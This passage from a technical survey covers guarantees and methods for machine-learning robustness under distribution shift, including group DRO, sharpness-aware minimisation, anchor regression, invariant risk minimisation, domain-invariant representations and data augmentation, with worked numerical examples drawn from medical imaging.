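The experiments used linear classifiers on eight small datasets and measured the worst error under changes in class frequency. Compared with ordinary training, weighting examples individually gave a worst-case error that was lower on two datasets, the same on one and higher on five. Weighting whole classes worked better. On the Adult dataset, it cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The improvement depends on the user knowing which groups will change in frequency, knowledge that group DRO also requires.

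Hu and colleagues point out that some earlier work shrinks the radius of the f-divergence ball as the training sample grows. Such a ball protects against chance fluctuations in the sample. Hu and colleagues instead keep the radius fixed to protect against an actual change of distribution.

### Steepness in deep networks

A deep network is not linear in its inputs, so the exact formula no longer applies. Gao and colleagues replace the weight norm with the gradient of the loss with respect to the example, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the example moves. For smooth losses and small ρ,

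worst-case loss ≈ training loss + ρ × (size of the gradient over the training examples)

If every example may move by up to ρ, "size" means the average length of the gradient. If ρ instead limits the root-mean-square distance that examples move, "size" means the root-mean-square length of the gradient. The first version is closely related to adversarial training.

The approximation's remainder is at most hρ² if the gradient changes by at most h per unit of distance, so a guarantee at a fixed radius requires a value for h. Without one, a penalty of zero doesn't rule out a steep rise in loss nearby, because a network's loss might be flat at every training example and climb a short distance away. The theorem lets ρ shrink to zero as the sample grows, which suits sampling error better than a lasting change of scanner.

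A Lipschitz constant for the whole network would avoid the remainder. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a simple upper bound on this constant. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, never stretch a change, so a ReLU network of ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of output, a shift of 0.05 could raise it by up to about 51, which is useless as a guarantee.

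The true constant may be much smaller, because different layers can stretch different directions. Suppose the odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the opposite. Each pair of layers leaves its input unchanged, so the constant for all ten is 1, although the product of the norms is 1,024. The constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any realistic scan.

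Weight decay, the usual penalty in deep learning, adds the sum S of all squared weights to the training loss. A layer's spectral norm is at most the square root of the sum of its own squared weights, so the product of the spectral norms over k layers is at most (S/k)^(k/2). For ten layers with a million weights in total, of typical size 0.02, S is 400 and the limit is 40⁵, or about 100 million. Smaller weights reduce this limit, but it starts out too large to be useful.

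In many networks, weight decay does not act directly on steepness. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, note that when a batch-normalisation layer follows a convolutional layer, multiplying the convolutional weights by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay may still help in practice. Among 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, those with higher weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on three shifted versions of the dataset, when models trained with dropout or a related method were compared separately from those trained without. This association does not establish a bound on the error.

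Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero during training. Gao and colleagues list it among the methods approximately equivalent to a penalty, and for a linear model with squared loss the penalty is easy to derive. If each input is zero with probability p, and the rest are scaled up by 1/(1 − p) to compensate, the expected loss on an example is

(y − β·x)² + (p/(1 − p)) × Σ βⱼ²xⱼ²

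The second term discourages reliance on any single large input. But it comes from averaging over random deletions, and a deployment site may always lack the same measurements. With 20 inputs and p = ½, each pattern of missing inputs has a probability of about one in a million. The average loss therefore guarantees only that the loss under a given pattern is at most about a million times the average.

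### Flat minima

Another approach is to look for flat minima of the training loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better. Foret and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2021 as a way to find them. At each step, SAM moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

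This might help when the inputs change because, in a linear model, raising one weight by 1% has the same effect on the output as raising the corresponding input by 1%. A model that tolerates relative changes in its weights therefore also tolerates some changes in its inputs. However, a shift can move each example in whichever direction is worst for that example, while a change to the weights affects every example in the same way.

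Flatness alone cannot bound the error on Q if Q is unrestricted. In the alternating-points example, any classifier's flatness is the same under both sets of deployment labels, but its error is at least 50% under one of them.

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, prove a bound that includes the shift. They divide the possible examples into cells within which the model's loss varies by at most ε. Apart from a sampling term, the loss on Q is at most the training loss, plus 2ε, plus the maximum loss multiplied by a distance between the shares of training and deployment examples in each cell. For networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, they show that a flatter minimum gives a smaller upper limit on ε. Flatness does not reduce the distance, and if 10% of deployment examples fall in cells with no training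 examples, the distance term is at least 10% of the maximum loss. Each cell contains pairs of inputs and labels, so measuring the distance also requires labels from Q.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) compared SAM with Adam, a standard training algorithm, on four benchmarks with shifted data. SAM did better by 0.82% on average and its strongest variants by 1.52%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) links augmentations that densely cover the surroundings of each image to flatter minima and greater robustness, and supports this with experiments on image corruptions, attacks and changes of domain. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), a new measure of flatness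 correlates with the gap between training and test performance across several convolutional networks, but that gap can be small on P while the error on Q is large.

If SAM improves a model, that does not show that flatness is the reason. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained several kinds of image classifier with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. The regularised models were often more accurate, better calibrated and more robust than the others, but they also often sat in sharper minima. Even models trained with SAM often did so, by measures designed to ignore rescalings of the weights that leave the model's function unchanged.

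Andriushchenko and colleagues had already studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet. Nearly all the versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the flatter ones consistently made more errors on the shifted test sets, the opposite of the expected pattern. The likely reason is that higher learning rates during fine-tuning tend to lead to flatter minima but also alter CLIP's original features more, and those features were more robust to shift. The study also included 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. Their error on one shifted test ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error and sharpness was at most 0.04.

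*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares how well models tolerate changes to their own weights. A model trained with random noise in its weights had a flatter training loss than all three SAM models, but two of the SAM models had a flatter test loss. If flatness on the training set does not reliably predict tolerance to weight changes on new data from the same source, it is weak evidence of tolerance to a new scanner.

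In 2026 Walter and colleagues turned a flatness measure into a certificate for how far an input can move before the loss rises by more than a chosen amount. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, refutes the certificate with three training examples. All have the input 1, and their labels are 1, 1 and 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. Moving the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, over 210 times the certificate's limit of 0.000011.

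The error is to treat a minimum of the average loss as a minimum for each example. At the best model, the slopes of the individual examples' losses with respect to the weights are −⅓, −⅓ and +⅔, which sum to zero although none is zero. The certificate drops these slopes and keeps only the curvature. Opazo changed the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in each of five trained networks, moving each feature vector by 0.3% of its length in the direction that raised the loss fastest. In every case the loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed.

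Opazo also proves a corrected bound. If a feature vector moves by a distance t, the loss rises by at most

g·t + D²t²/8

where g is the length of the loss gradient at the original features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. In the three-example case this gives 0.0023165, against an actual rise of 0.0023158. On the trained networks the bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was typically within 4% of the true rise for the smallest changes, but 38 times too high when features moved by 1% of their length. To apply it to the scans themselves, one needs a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers, and the product of their spectral norms may again be far too large to be useful.

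## Using data from several groups or environments

Training data often come from several hospitals, scanner models, patient groups or years. If developers record the source of each example, they can see how the distribution has varied so far, which is some evidence about how it will vary in use.

Group DRO assumes that the training distribution P is a mixture of known groups with distributions P₁ to P_m. Its ambiguity set contains every other mixture of the same groups, so their shares may change but the distribution within each group may not. A model's loss on a mixture is a weighted average of its losses on the groups. It therefore never exceeds the largest group loss, and it reaches that value if the worst group makes up all of Q. Group DRO minimises this worst case:

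minimise over h in H: the maximum over groups g of E_g[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

Suppose a model errs on 2% of a majority group, which makes up 95% of patients, and on 60% of the minority. Its average error is 4.9%. At a hospital where the groups are equal in size, its error is 31%, and at one that treats only the minority, it is 60%. A second model that errs on 8% of the majority and 10% of the minority has a higher average error, 8.1%, but its error is at most 10% for any mix of the two groups. Group DRO would select the second model.

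Knowing the groups makes the guarantee much tighter. A hospital that treats only the minority has a density ratio of 20 for those patients. If we knew only that the ratio is at most 20 and that the average error is 8.1%, we could not rule out an error of 100% there. Knowing the error in each group lowers the bound to 10%.

That bound covers only mixtures of the known groups, not a new group or a change within a group. For example, if the model is wrong about exactly the tenth of minority patients who have a certain implant, its error at a clinic that treats only those patients would be 100%.

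Developers can obtain the guarantee for any model, however they trained it, by testing it on held-out examples from each group. Some groups are small, though, which makes their guarantees looser. With four groups and 95% confidence overall, a group with 56 held-out examples has a Hoeffding margin of 20 percentage points.

### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried group DRO on three tasks where an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label:

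- Waterbirds contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions. Of 206,175 training pairs, 1,521 are entailments with such a word.

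Each combination of label and attribute is a group. The team fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the first two tasks and BERT on the third. With the usual settings, ordinary training produced models that correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5% on the three tasks, but accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds and made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

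When a network fits every training example, its training loss is near zero in every group, so group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, has almost nothing left to improve. The gap between training and test error can still be much larger for a rare group.

Stronger regularisation reduced the gap. Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight-decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which prevented the models from fitting all the examples. Ordinary training then fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%. For BERT, more weight decay did not help, but stopping training early did, giving a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training.

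In group DRO, the choice of groups determines which shifts the model is trained to handle. The penalty limits overfitting, so that a low training loss in each group indicates a low loss on new data from that group, whereas in Wasserstein DRO the strength of the penalty corresponds to the size of the shift.

In a final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings of each method and added upweighting, which samples every group equally often. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

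| Task | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. All three methods used worst-group accuracy on validation data to set the stopping point for training, so even ordinary training needed group labels here.

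Upweighting trains the model for one mixture, in which all groups have equal shares. Group DRO changes the weights during training. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, so groups with high losses count for more. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed set of weights would give the same model. Sagawa and colleagues show that this can fail for non-convex losses, as in neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

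### Why reweighting can return to ordinary training

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses every method that weights the training examples and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. The weights may be fixed, as in importance weighting, or change during training, as in group DRO.

A small linear model shows how reweighting the training examples can leave the final model unchanged. It has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples: input (1, 0, 1) with target 1, and input (0, 1, 1) with target 0. With squared loss, each gradient step adds some multiple of each input to the parameters, so the parameters always have the form α(1, 0, 1) + β(0, 1, 1). Only α = ⅔ and β = −⅓ fit both targets, which gives the parameters (⅔, −⅓, ⅓). Weighting the second example a hundred times more heavily changes the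 path training takes, but it still ends at these parameters.

The same argument works for any linear model whose training inputs are linearly independent, if the training error goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the example weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small enough, the difference between the network's predictions with and without reweighting shrinks to zero as the width grows.

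A weak penalty changes little. If the penalised network's training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of a network trained ordinarily, without a penalty, by an amount of order √ε. The weights matter only if the penalty raises the training loss noticeably, which agrees with the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

If a linear classifier can separate the classes, training it with the logistic loss makes its parameters grow without limit, because no finite parameters minimise the loss. The direction of the parameters converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whatever positive weights the training examples have. The max-margin classifier keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by a weight w has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. This fixed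 reduction becomes negligible as the margins grow.

This suggests changing the loss. If the loss instead falls like 1/m², where m is the margin, a weight of 16 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, and this still matters when margins are large. For linear classifiers, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that the final classifier depends on the weights when the loss is polynomial in this way. Zhai and colleagues also suggest more data or better pretraining, because in their theorems the result of training depends on the training examples and the starting parameters.

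The theorems assume an idealised network and training that continues for as long as necessary. ResNet50 is not such a network, and with it group DRO beat ordinary training on Waterbirds, 76.9% to 60.0%, when both fitted the training set perfectly. The theorems' conclusion also need not hold if training stops early. Zhai and colleagues reply that in DomainBed and another large comparison, methods of this kind did not improve significantly on ordinary training even with early stopping.

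### Anchor regression

Mixtures only interpolate between the groups in the training data. If two hospitals use different doses of a drug, a third may use a higher dose than either. Anchor regression covers such shifts, assuming the variables are related linearly.

An anchor A is a variable that influences the others and that none of them influences, such as the hospital a patient attends. Let r = Y − b·X be the residual of a linear prediction of Y from X, and let P_A r be the part of r that a linear function of A can predict. If A records the hospital, P_A r is the average residual at the patient's hospital. All variables have mean zero. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose to

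minimise over b: E_P[ (r − P_A r)² ] + γ E_P[ (P_A r)² ]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises residuals that differ systematically between hospitals.

The theorem concerns linear systems in which X, Y and some hidden variables H depend on one another, on the anchors and on independent noise. A shift adds a vector v to the equations for X, Y and H, and its effects spread through the system. Let M be the matrix of the anchors' direct effects in training. The anchor regression objective then equals the exact worst-case squared loss over all shifts v with

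v vᵀ ⪯ γ M E_P[A Aᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that, in every direction, the squared size of v is at most γ times the average squared shift that the anchors caused in that direction during training. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions where the anchors caused none.

One of the paper's examples can be read as a case of drug doses. Half the patients attend a hospital with A = 1 and half a hospital with A = −1. The dose is X = A + H + noise, where H is the severity of the illness, which nobody recorded. The side effects are Y = X + 2H + noise. H and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a new hospital has t in place of A, the expected squared loss of the prediction b·X is

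(b − 1)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1

| Method | b | Loss at t = 1 | Loss at t = √5 | Loss at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect of the dose | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 guarantees a loss of at most 4.4 for every dose shift of up to √5 (about 2.2) in either direction. Group DRO would choose the same b as least squares here, because both training hospitals have t² = 1 and therefore have the same loss for any b. Using the true causal effect protects against dose shifts of any size, but it gives a higher loss than anchor regression for moderate shifts.

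If a new hospital instead has sicker patients, with H higher by √5 and t = 0, anchor regression has a loss of 18.7. The guarantee does not cover this shift because the two training hospitals differed only in their doses. If they had also differed in severity, the guarantee would have covered some changes in H. As with a Wasserstein radius, one has to choose γ using knowledge of how large future shifts may be.

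### Invariant risk minimisation

Anchor regression needs variables that are linearly related, and pixels are not. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues sought a method for such inputs. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels in deserts. It may learn to recognise the landscape and then misclassify a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

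Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every training environment. The hope was that such a predictor would rely on causes and would work in all related environments, including ones far from any training mixture. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the paper proposes a version called IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself:

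minimise over Φ: Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + κ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and κ is the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero in an environment if no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss there.

The standard test is Colored MNIST, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). The task is to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. A digit's colour matches its label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A classifier that uses colour alone is 85% accurate on the training data and 10% on the test, while one that identifies every digit correctly from its shape is 75% accurate on both.

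Under squared loss, with the label, the shape s and the colour z each coded as +1 or −1, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.6z in one training environment and 0.8z in the other, so no nonzero multiple of z has zero penalty in both. The best prediction from shape alone is 0.5s in both. Among predictions of the form a·s + b·z with zero penalty, 0.5s has the lowest loss, so IRMv1 with a very large κ ignores colour.

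This success depends on the label noise. If only 10% of the labels are wrong, the best prediction from shape is 0.8s, with a loss of 0.36 in every environment. But 0.625s + 0.331z also has zero penalty, and its training losses are lower, at 0.30 and 0.24. IRMv1 therefore selects it, although its test loss is 0.76. Its sign still follows the shape, so only the predicted values get worse, not the predicted labels. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that IRMv1 can miss the invariance even on simple problems like this one, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They attribute this to IRMv1 only checking whether rescaling the predictions would help, whereas the full IRM problem considers every classifier on top of Φ. They also find IRM extremely sensitive to sampling error.

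### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study the original IRM objective with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, the label determines the average of some invariant features in the same way in every environment, and the average of d_e environmental features in a way that differs between environments. The input is a function of all these features.

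If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e environments, except in degenerate cases. If there are d_e or fewer environments and their averages are linearly independent, a predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the IRM constraint and has a strictly lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

For example, take two environmental features with equal, constant variance. Among positive examples, they average (2, 1) at one hospital and (1, 2) at another, and among negative examples the signs are reversed. Their sum averages 3 for positives and −3 for negatives at both hospitals, so it looks invariant. A third training hospital with positive averages of (3, −1) would show that it isn't, because the sum there averages 2 for positives. Without that hospital, IRM uses the sum, even though its relationship to the label is reversed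 at a hospital where the positive averages are (−1, −2).

Each new environment removes one such combination. With 100 environmental features, IRM needs 101 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare this with the condition in the original IRM paper, which requires at least 111 if there are also 10 invariant features. Photographs may have far more than 100 environmental features, and few datasets have so many environments.

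When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, extra environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. Nearly all training examples lie near those environments (all but at most about 4 in a million in one setting with 100 environmental features), so the penalty is tiny and the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on almost every input. If the environmental features there also point strongly enough to the wrong label, it is wrong on nearly every input.

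This theorem shows that a predictor with a low value of the IRM objective can still fail in distant environments, which are the reason for using IRM. It does not show that training would find such a predictor. The paper argues that if the training environments cover the range of future ones, ordinary training or DRO should do as well as IRM.

### Matching the representations of two domains

IRM requires the relationship between representation and label to be the same in every environment. The older domain-invariant representations discussed earlier instead have the same distribution under P and Q. A domain-adversarial network trains one part to predict an input's domain from its representation, and the rest to prevent this and to classify the labelled examples from P.

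This can fail when the joint error λ is large, as the one-bit representation showed, and the matching can itself make λ large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 under P and between 1 and 2 under Q. The label is 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere. A classifier that predicts 1 exactly on this interval makes no errors on either domain, so λ = 0. Suppose the representation adds 1 to inputs from P and subtracts 1 from inputs from Q. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, but the upper half has label 1 under P and label 0 under Q, and the lower half has the reverse. Any classifier is then right on one domain exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its two errors add up to 100%, and reducing the error on P increases the error on Q.

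Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that the data may not reveal which representation is harmful. Their inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. P covers the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and Q covers the other two. A representation can keep either the vertical or the horizontal coordinate. Each has the same distribution under P as under Q, and each allows perfect classification on P, where "upper" and "left" coincide. On Q, the classifier that uses the vertical coordinate still makes no errors, but the one that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong. This failure occurs under covariate shift, even though a perfect invariant representation exists.

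Label shift makes exact matching harmful in every case. If the representation has the same distribution under P and Q, any classifier that uses it predicts "malignant" equally often under both. In the breast data described earlier, 46% of cases were malignant at Duke and 26% at Emory. The share of malignant predictions must miss the true share by at least 20 percentage points in total across the two sites, so the two error rates add up to at least 20%. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker bound that also covers imperfect matching:

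err_P + err_Q ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(representations))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. For exact matching between Duke and Emory, the bound is only 1.6%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this kind of bound to conclude that learning invariant representations while minimising the error on P is fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ.

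Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. The experiment did not isolate class frequencies as the cause of the decline. The decline is a problem in practice because a developer without target labels cannot see when it begins.

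## Using data augmentation: coverage of the chosen transformations

A developer with data from only one hospital cannot compare sites, but can imitate some of the differences between them by altering the scans, for example by changing the contrast or adding noise. Data augmentation in effect replaces the training distribution P with an augmented distribution P̃, where each example is drawn from P and then altered at random.

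The usual guarantees then apply to P̃. If developers alter each of 10,000 held-out examples once, at random, the Hoeffding margin for the error on P̃ is again 1.2 percentage points. The implications for the deployment distribution Q depend on how much of P̃ resembles Q. If a fifth of the augmented examples follow Q exactly, the density ratio of Q to P̃ is at most 5, so an error of 2% on P̃ guarantees an error of at most 10% on Q. If no augmented example could have come from Q, the error on P̃ alone does not bound the error on Q.

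### Symmetries and random noise

Some alterations leave P unchanged. Suppose mirrored mammograms are as common as the originals and have the same diagnoses. The operations "mirror" and "do nothing" form a group, which means that combining any two of them gives another member and that each can be undone. Let f be any number computed from an example, such as the model's loss, and let f̄ be the average of f over the example's copies. Then f and f̄ have the same mean, and

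Var(f) = Var(f̄) + the average variance of f among the copies of one example

So averaging over the group never raises the variance. If the losses on a scan and its mirror image have a correlation of 0.5, f̄ has 75% of the variance of f, so 10,000 scans with their mirror images estimate the average loss as precisely as about 13,300 scans without them. Chen, Dobriban and Lee built a general theory of augmentation on this argument in 2020. *The Many Faces of Generalization* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a measure called "sample cover" for choosing the transformations that help most on a given dataset.

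Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) point out in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* that theories of this kind commonly assume the transformations form a group and aim at good performance on the training distribution P. These theories give no guarantee under distribution shift, because a transformation that leaves P unchanged cannot turn it into a different distribution Q.

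Random noise does change the distribution. Suppose each input of a linear model receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Averaged over the noise, the squared loss is

(y − β·x)² + σ²‖β‖²

so the noise acts as a norm penalty. Bishop showed in 1995 that small noise has approximately the same effect on a neural network, with the gradient of the output in place of β. The approximation drops a term that averages to zero when the network predicts the mean label for each input.

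This penalty is much weaker than the one for worst-case movements of the same length. Take a scan with 10,000 pixels, σ = 0.01 and ‖β‖ = 4. The noise moves the scan by a distance of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Almost all of that movement is in directions that do not affect the output, so it adds only 0.0016 to the squared loss. A movement of length 1 in the worst direction changes the output by 4, which raises the squared loss from 0 to 16. Training with noise therefore gives little protection against changes in the direction to which the model is most sensitive.

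### A guarantee for a stated collection of transformations

Montasser and colleagues define the ambiguity set by a collection of transformations. Each transformation T turns P into a distribution T(P), which draws an example from P, applies T to the input and keeps the label. The aim is a classifier with a low error on T(P) for every T in the collection. Let OPT be the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the class H achieves. The learning rule is to

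minimise over h in H: the maximum over T of the error of h on the transformed training examples

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting classifier has an error of at most OPT + ε under every transformation, if the number of training examples is of order

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here V is the VC dimension of the combined class, whose members apply some T to the input and then some h in H. With this many examples, the training error is close to the true error for every pair of h and T at once, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case training error also has nearly the lowest worst-case true error.

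Adding more transformations loosens the guarantee only slightly. For a finite class H and k transformations, the bound on the gap between true and training error is √( (ln|H| + ln k + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ). With a million models and 10,000 examples, going from one transformation to 1,000 raises the bound from 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Learning from k separate hospitals, by contrast, takes a number of examples proportional to k, because each hospital has to supply its own. With augmentation, a developer who knows the transformations can turn each example into k examples.

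For linear transformations, such as masking part of an image, V can be as small as the VC dimension of H. If a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, then applying T first has the same effect as replacing W with WT. So if the first layer can be any matrix, the transformations add no new classifiers to H. Montasser and colleagues also list convolutional networks, but masking followed by a convolution is not generally equivalent to another convolution, so this argument does not cover them directly. For other transformations, V can be much larger than the VC dimension of H. The paper constructs examples in which H has VC dimension 1, V is arbitrarily large, and every learner that returns a classifier from H needs on the order of V examples.

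Plain augmentation minimises the average error over transformations, not the maximum. This makes no difference if some classifier in H has zero error under every transformation, because an average of zero means that every error is zero. Otherwise plain augmentation can select a classifier with a high error under one transformation, just as ordinary training can select one with a high error on a small group.

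For a finite collection of k transformations, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only a program for ordinary training:

1. Give every transformation the same weight.
2. Draw training examples, alter each with a transformation picked according to the weights, and train a classifier on them.
3. Raise the weights of the transformations under which this classifier errs most, and return to step 2.

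The algorithm trains a new classifier in each of 8 ln(k)/ε² rounds, where k is the number of transformations. The final predictor picks one of these classifiers at random for each input. With enough examples, its error under every transformation is at most OPT + ε with high probability. But ten transformations and ε = 5% require about 7,400 rounds. Group DRO adjusts similar weights within a single training run, which takes far less computation for a neural network.

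The collection of transformations can also be too large. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so no classifier can do well on both upright and inverted digits. In an example from the paper, one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Their worst errors are equal, so the minimax rule may return the second. Montasser and colleagues propose an alternative that maximises the number of transformations with a low training error. With enough examples, if any classifier in H has an error of at most ε/3 under k transformations, the chosen classifier has an error of at most 3ε under at least k. A user can identify these transformations from the chosen classifier's training errors.

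According to the paper, a suitable transformation can produce almost any change in continuous inputs. The theory is still consistent with the impossibility theorems because it assumes that each input keeps its label when it moves. In the alternating-points example, moving every training point one place to the left produces the deployment inputs. Under this assumption their labels are 0, which rules out the world in which they are 1. A developer therefore has to know both which changes will occur and that they do not change the correct label.

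### Common methods and corruption benchmarks

Developers of image classifiers often use a general-purpose mixture of alterations instead of imitating a particular shift.

- RandAugment picks a fixed number of operations at random from a list that includes rotations and changes of contrast, and applies them one after another at a common strength. The developer sets only the number and the strength.
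- AugMix sends copies of the image through several short chains of random operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends this average with the original in a random proportion. It also adds a penalty to training when the model's predictions for the original and the altered versions differ.
- PixMix blends the image over several random rounds with intricate pictures such as fractals, by adding or multiplying pixel values.
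- DeepAugment and StyleAug pass the image through another neural network that redraws it with a different texture or style.

The usual tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C contains the test images under 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same for the larger ImageNet photographs.

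These scores can support a guarantee. CIFAR-10-C consists of 75 test sets of 10,000 images each. If developers fix the model before testing, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the true error for every one of the 75 is at most 1.9 percentage points above the measured error. The highest measured error plus this margin then bounds the error on any mixture of the tested corruptions. The bound does not cover an untested kind of corruption, or a severity between two that were tested, without some assumption about how the error varies.

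Published results usually give only the average accuracy over corruptions, which can be much higher than the accuracy on the worst one. In *DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025), an ordinarily trained network was 91% accurate on the most severe brightness corruption but 25% accurate on the most severe white noise. With AugMix, average accuracy over all the corruptions was 87%, but accuracy on white noise, averaged over the five severities, was 78%. The same paper proposes new severity levels, chosen so that a standard network is about equally accurate on every kind of corruption at a given level. This makes the average easier to interpret, although the levels then depend on the network used to set them.

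### The proximal-support condition

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, by Weebum Yoo and Sung Whan Yoon, offers a general explanation of why such methods help. It covers every label-preserving augmentation and any kind of shift. Its central assumption, the "proximal-support" condition, is that for some radius γ > 0, the augmentation has a positive probability density at every point within γ of the original image. Three theorems lead from this condition to a bound on the error under Q.

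The first theorem matches changes in the weights with changes in the input. Suppose a weight change of length 1 moves the network's output by at most 10, and every output change of length 2 can be produced by some input change of length at most 1. Then for any weight change of length 0.01, some input change of length at most 0.05 has the same effect on the output. The proof treats the network as linear in both its weights and its inputs, which is only approximately true for small changes.

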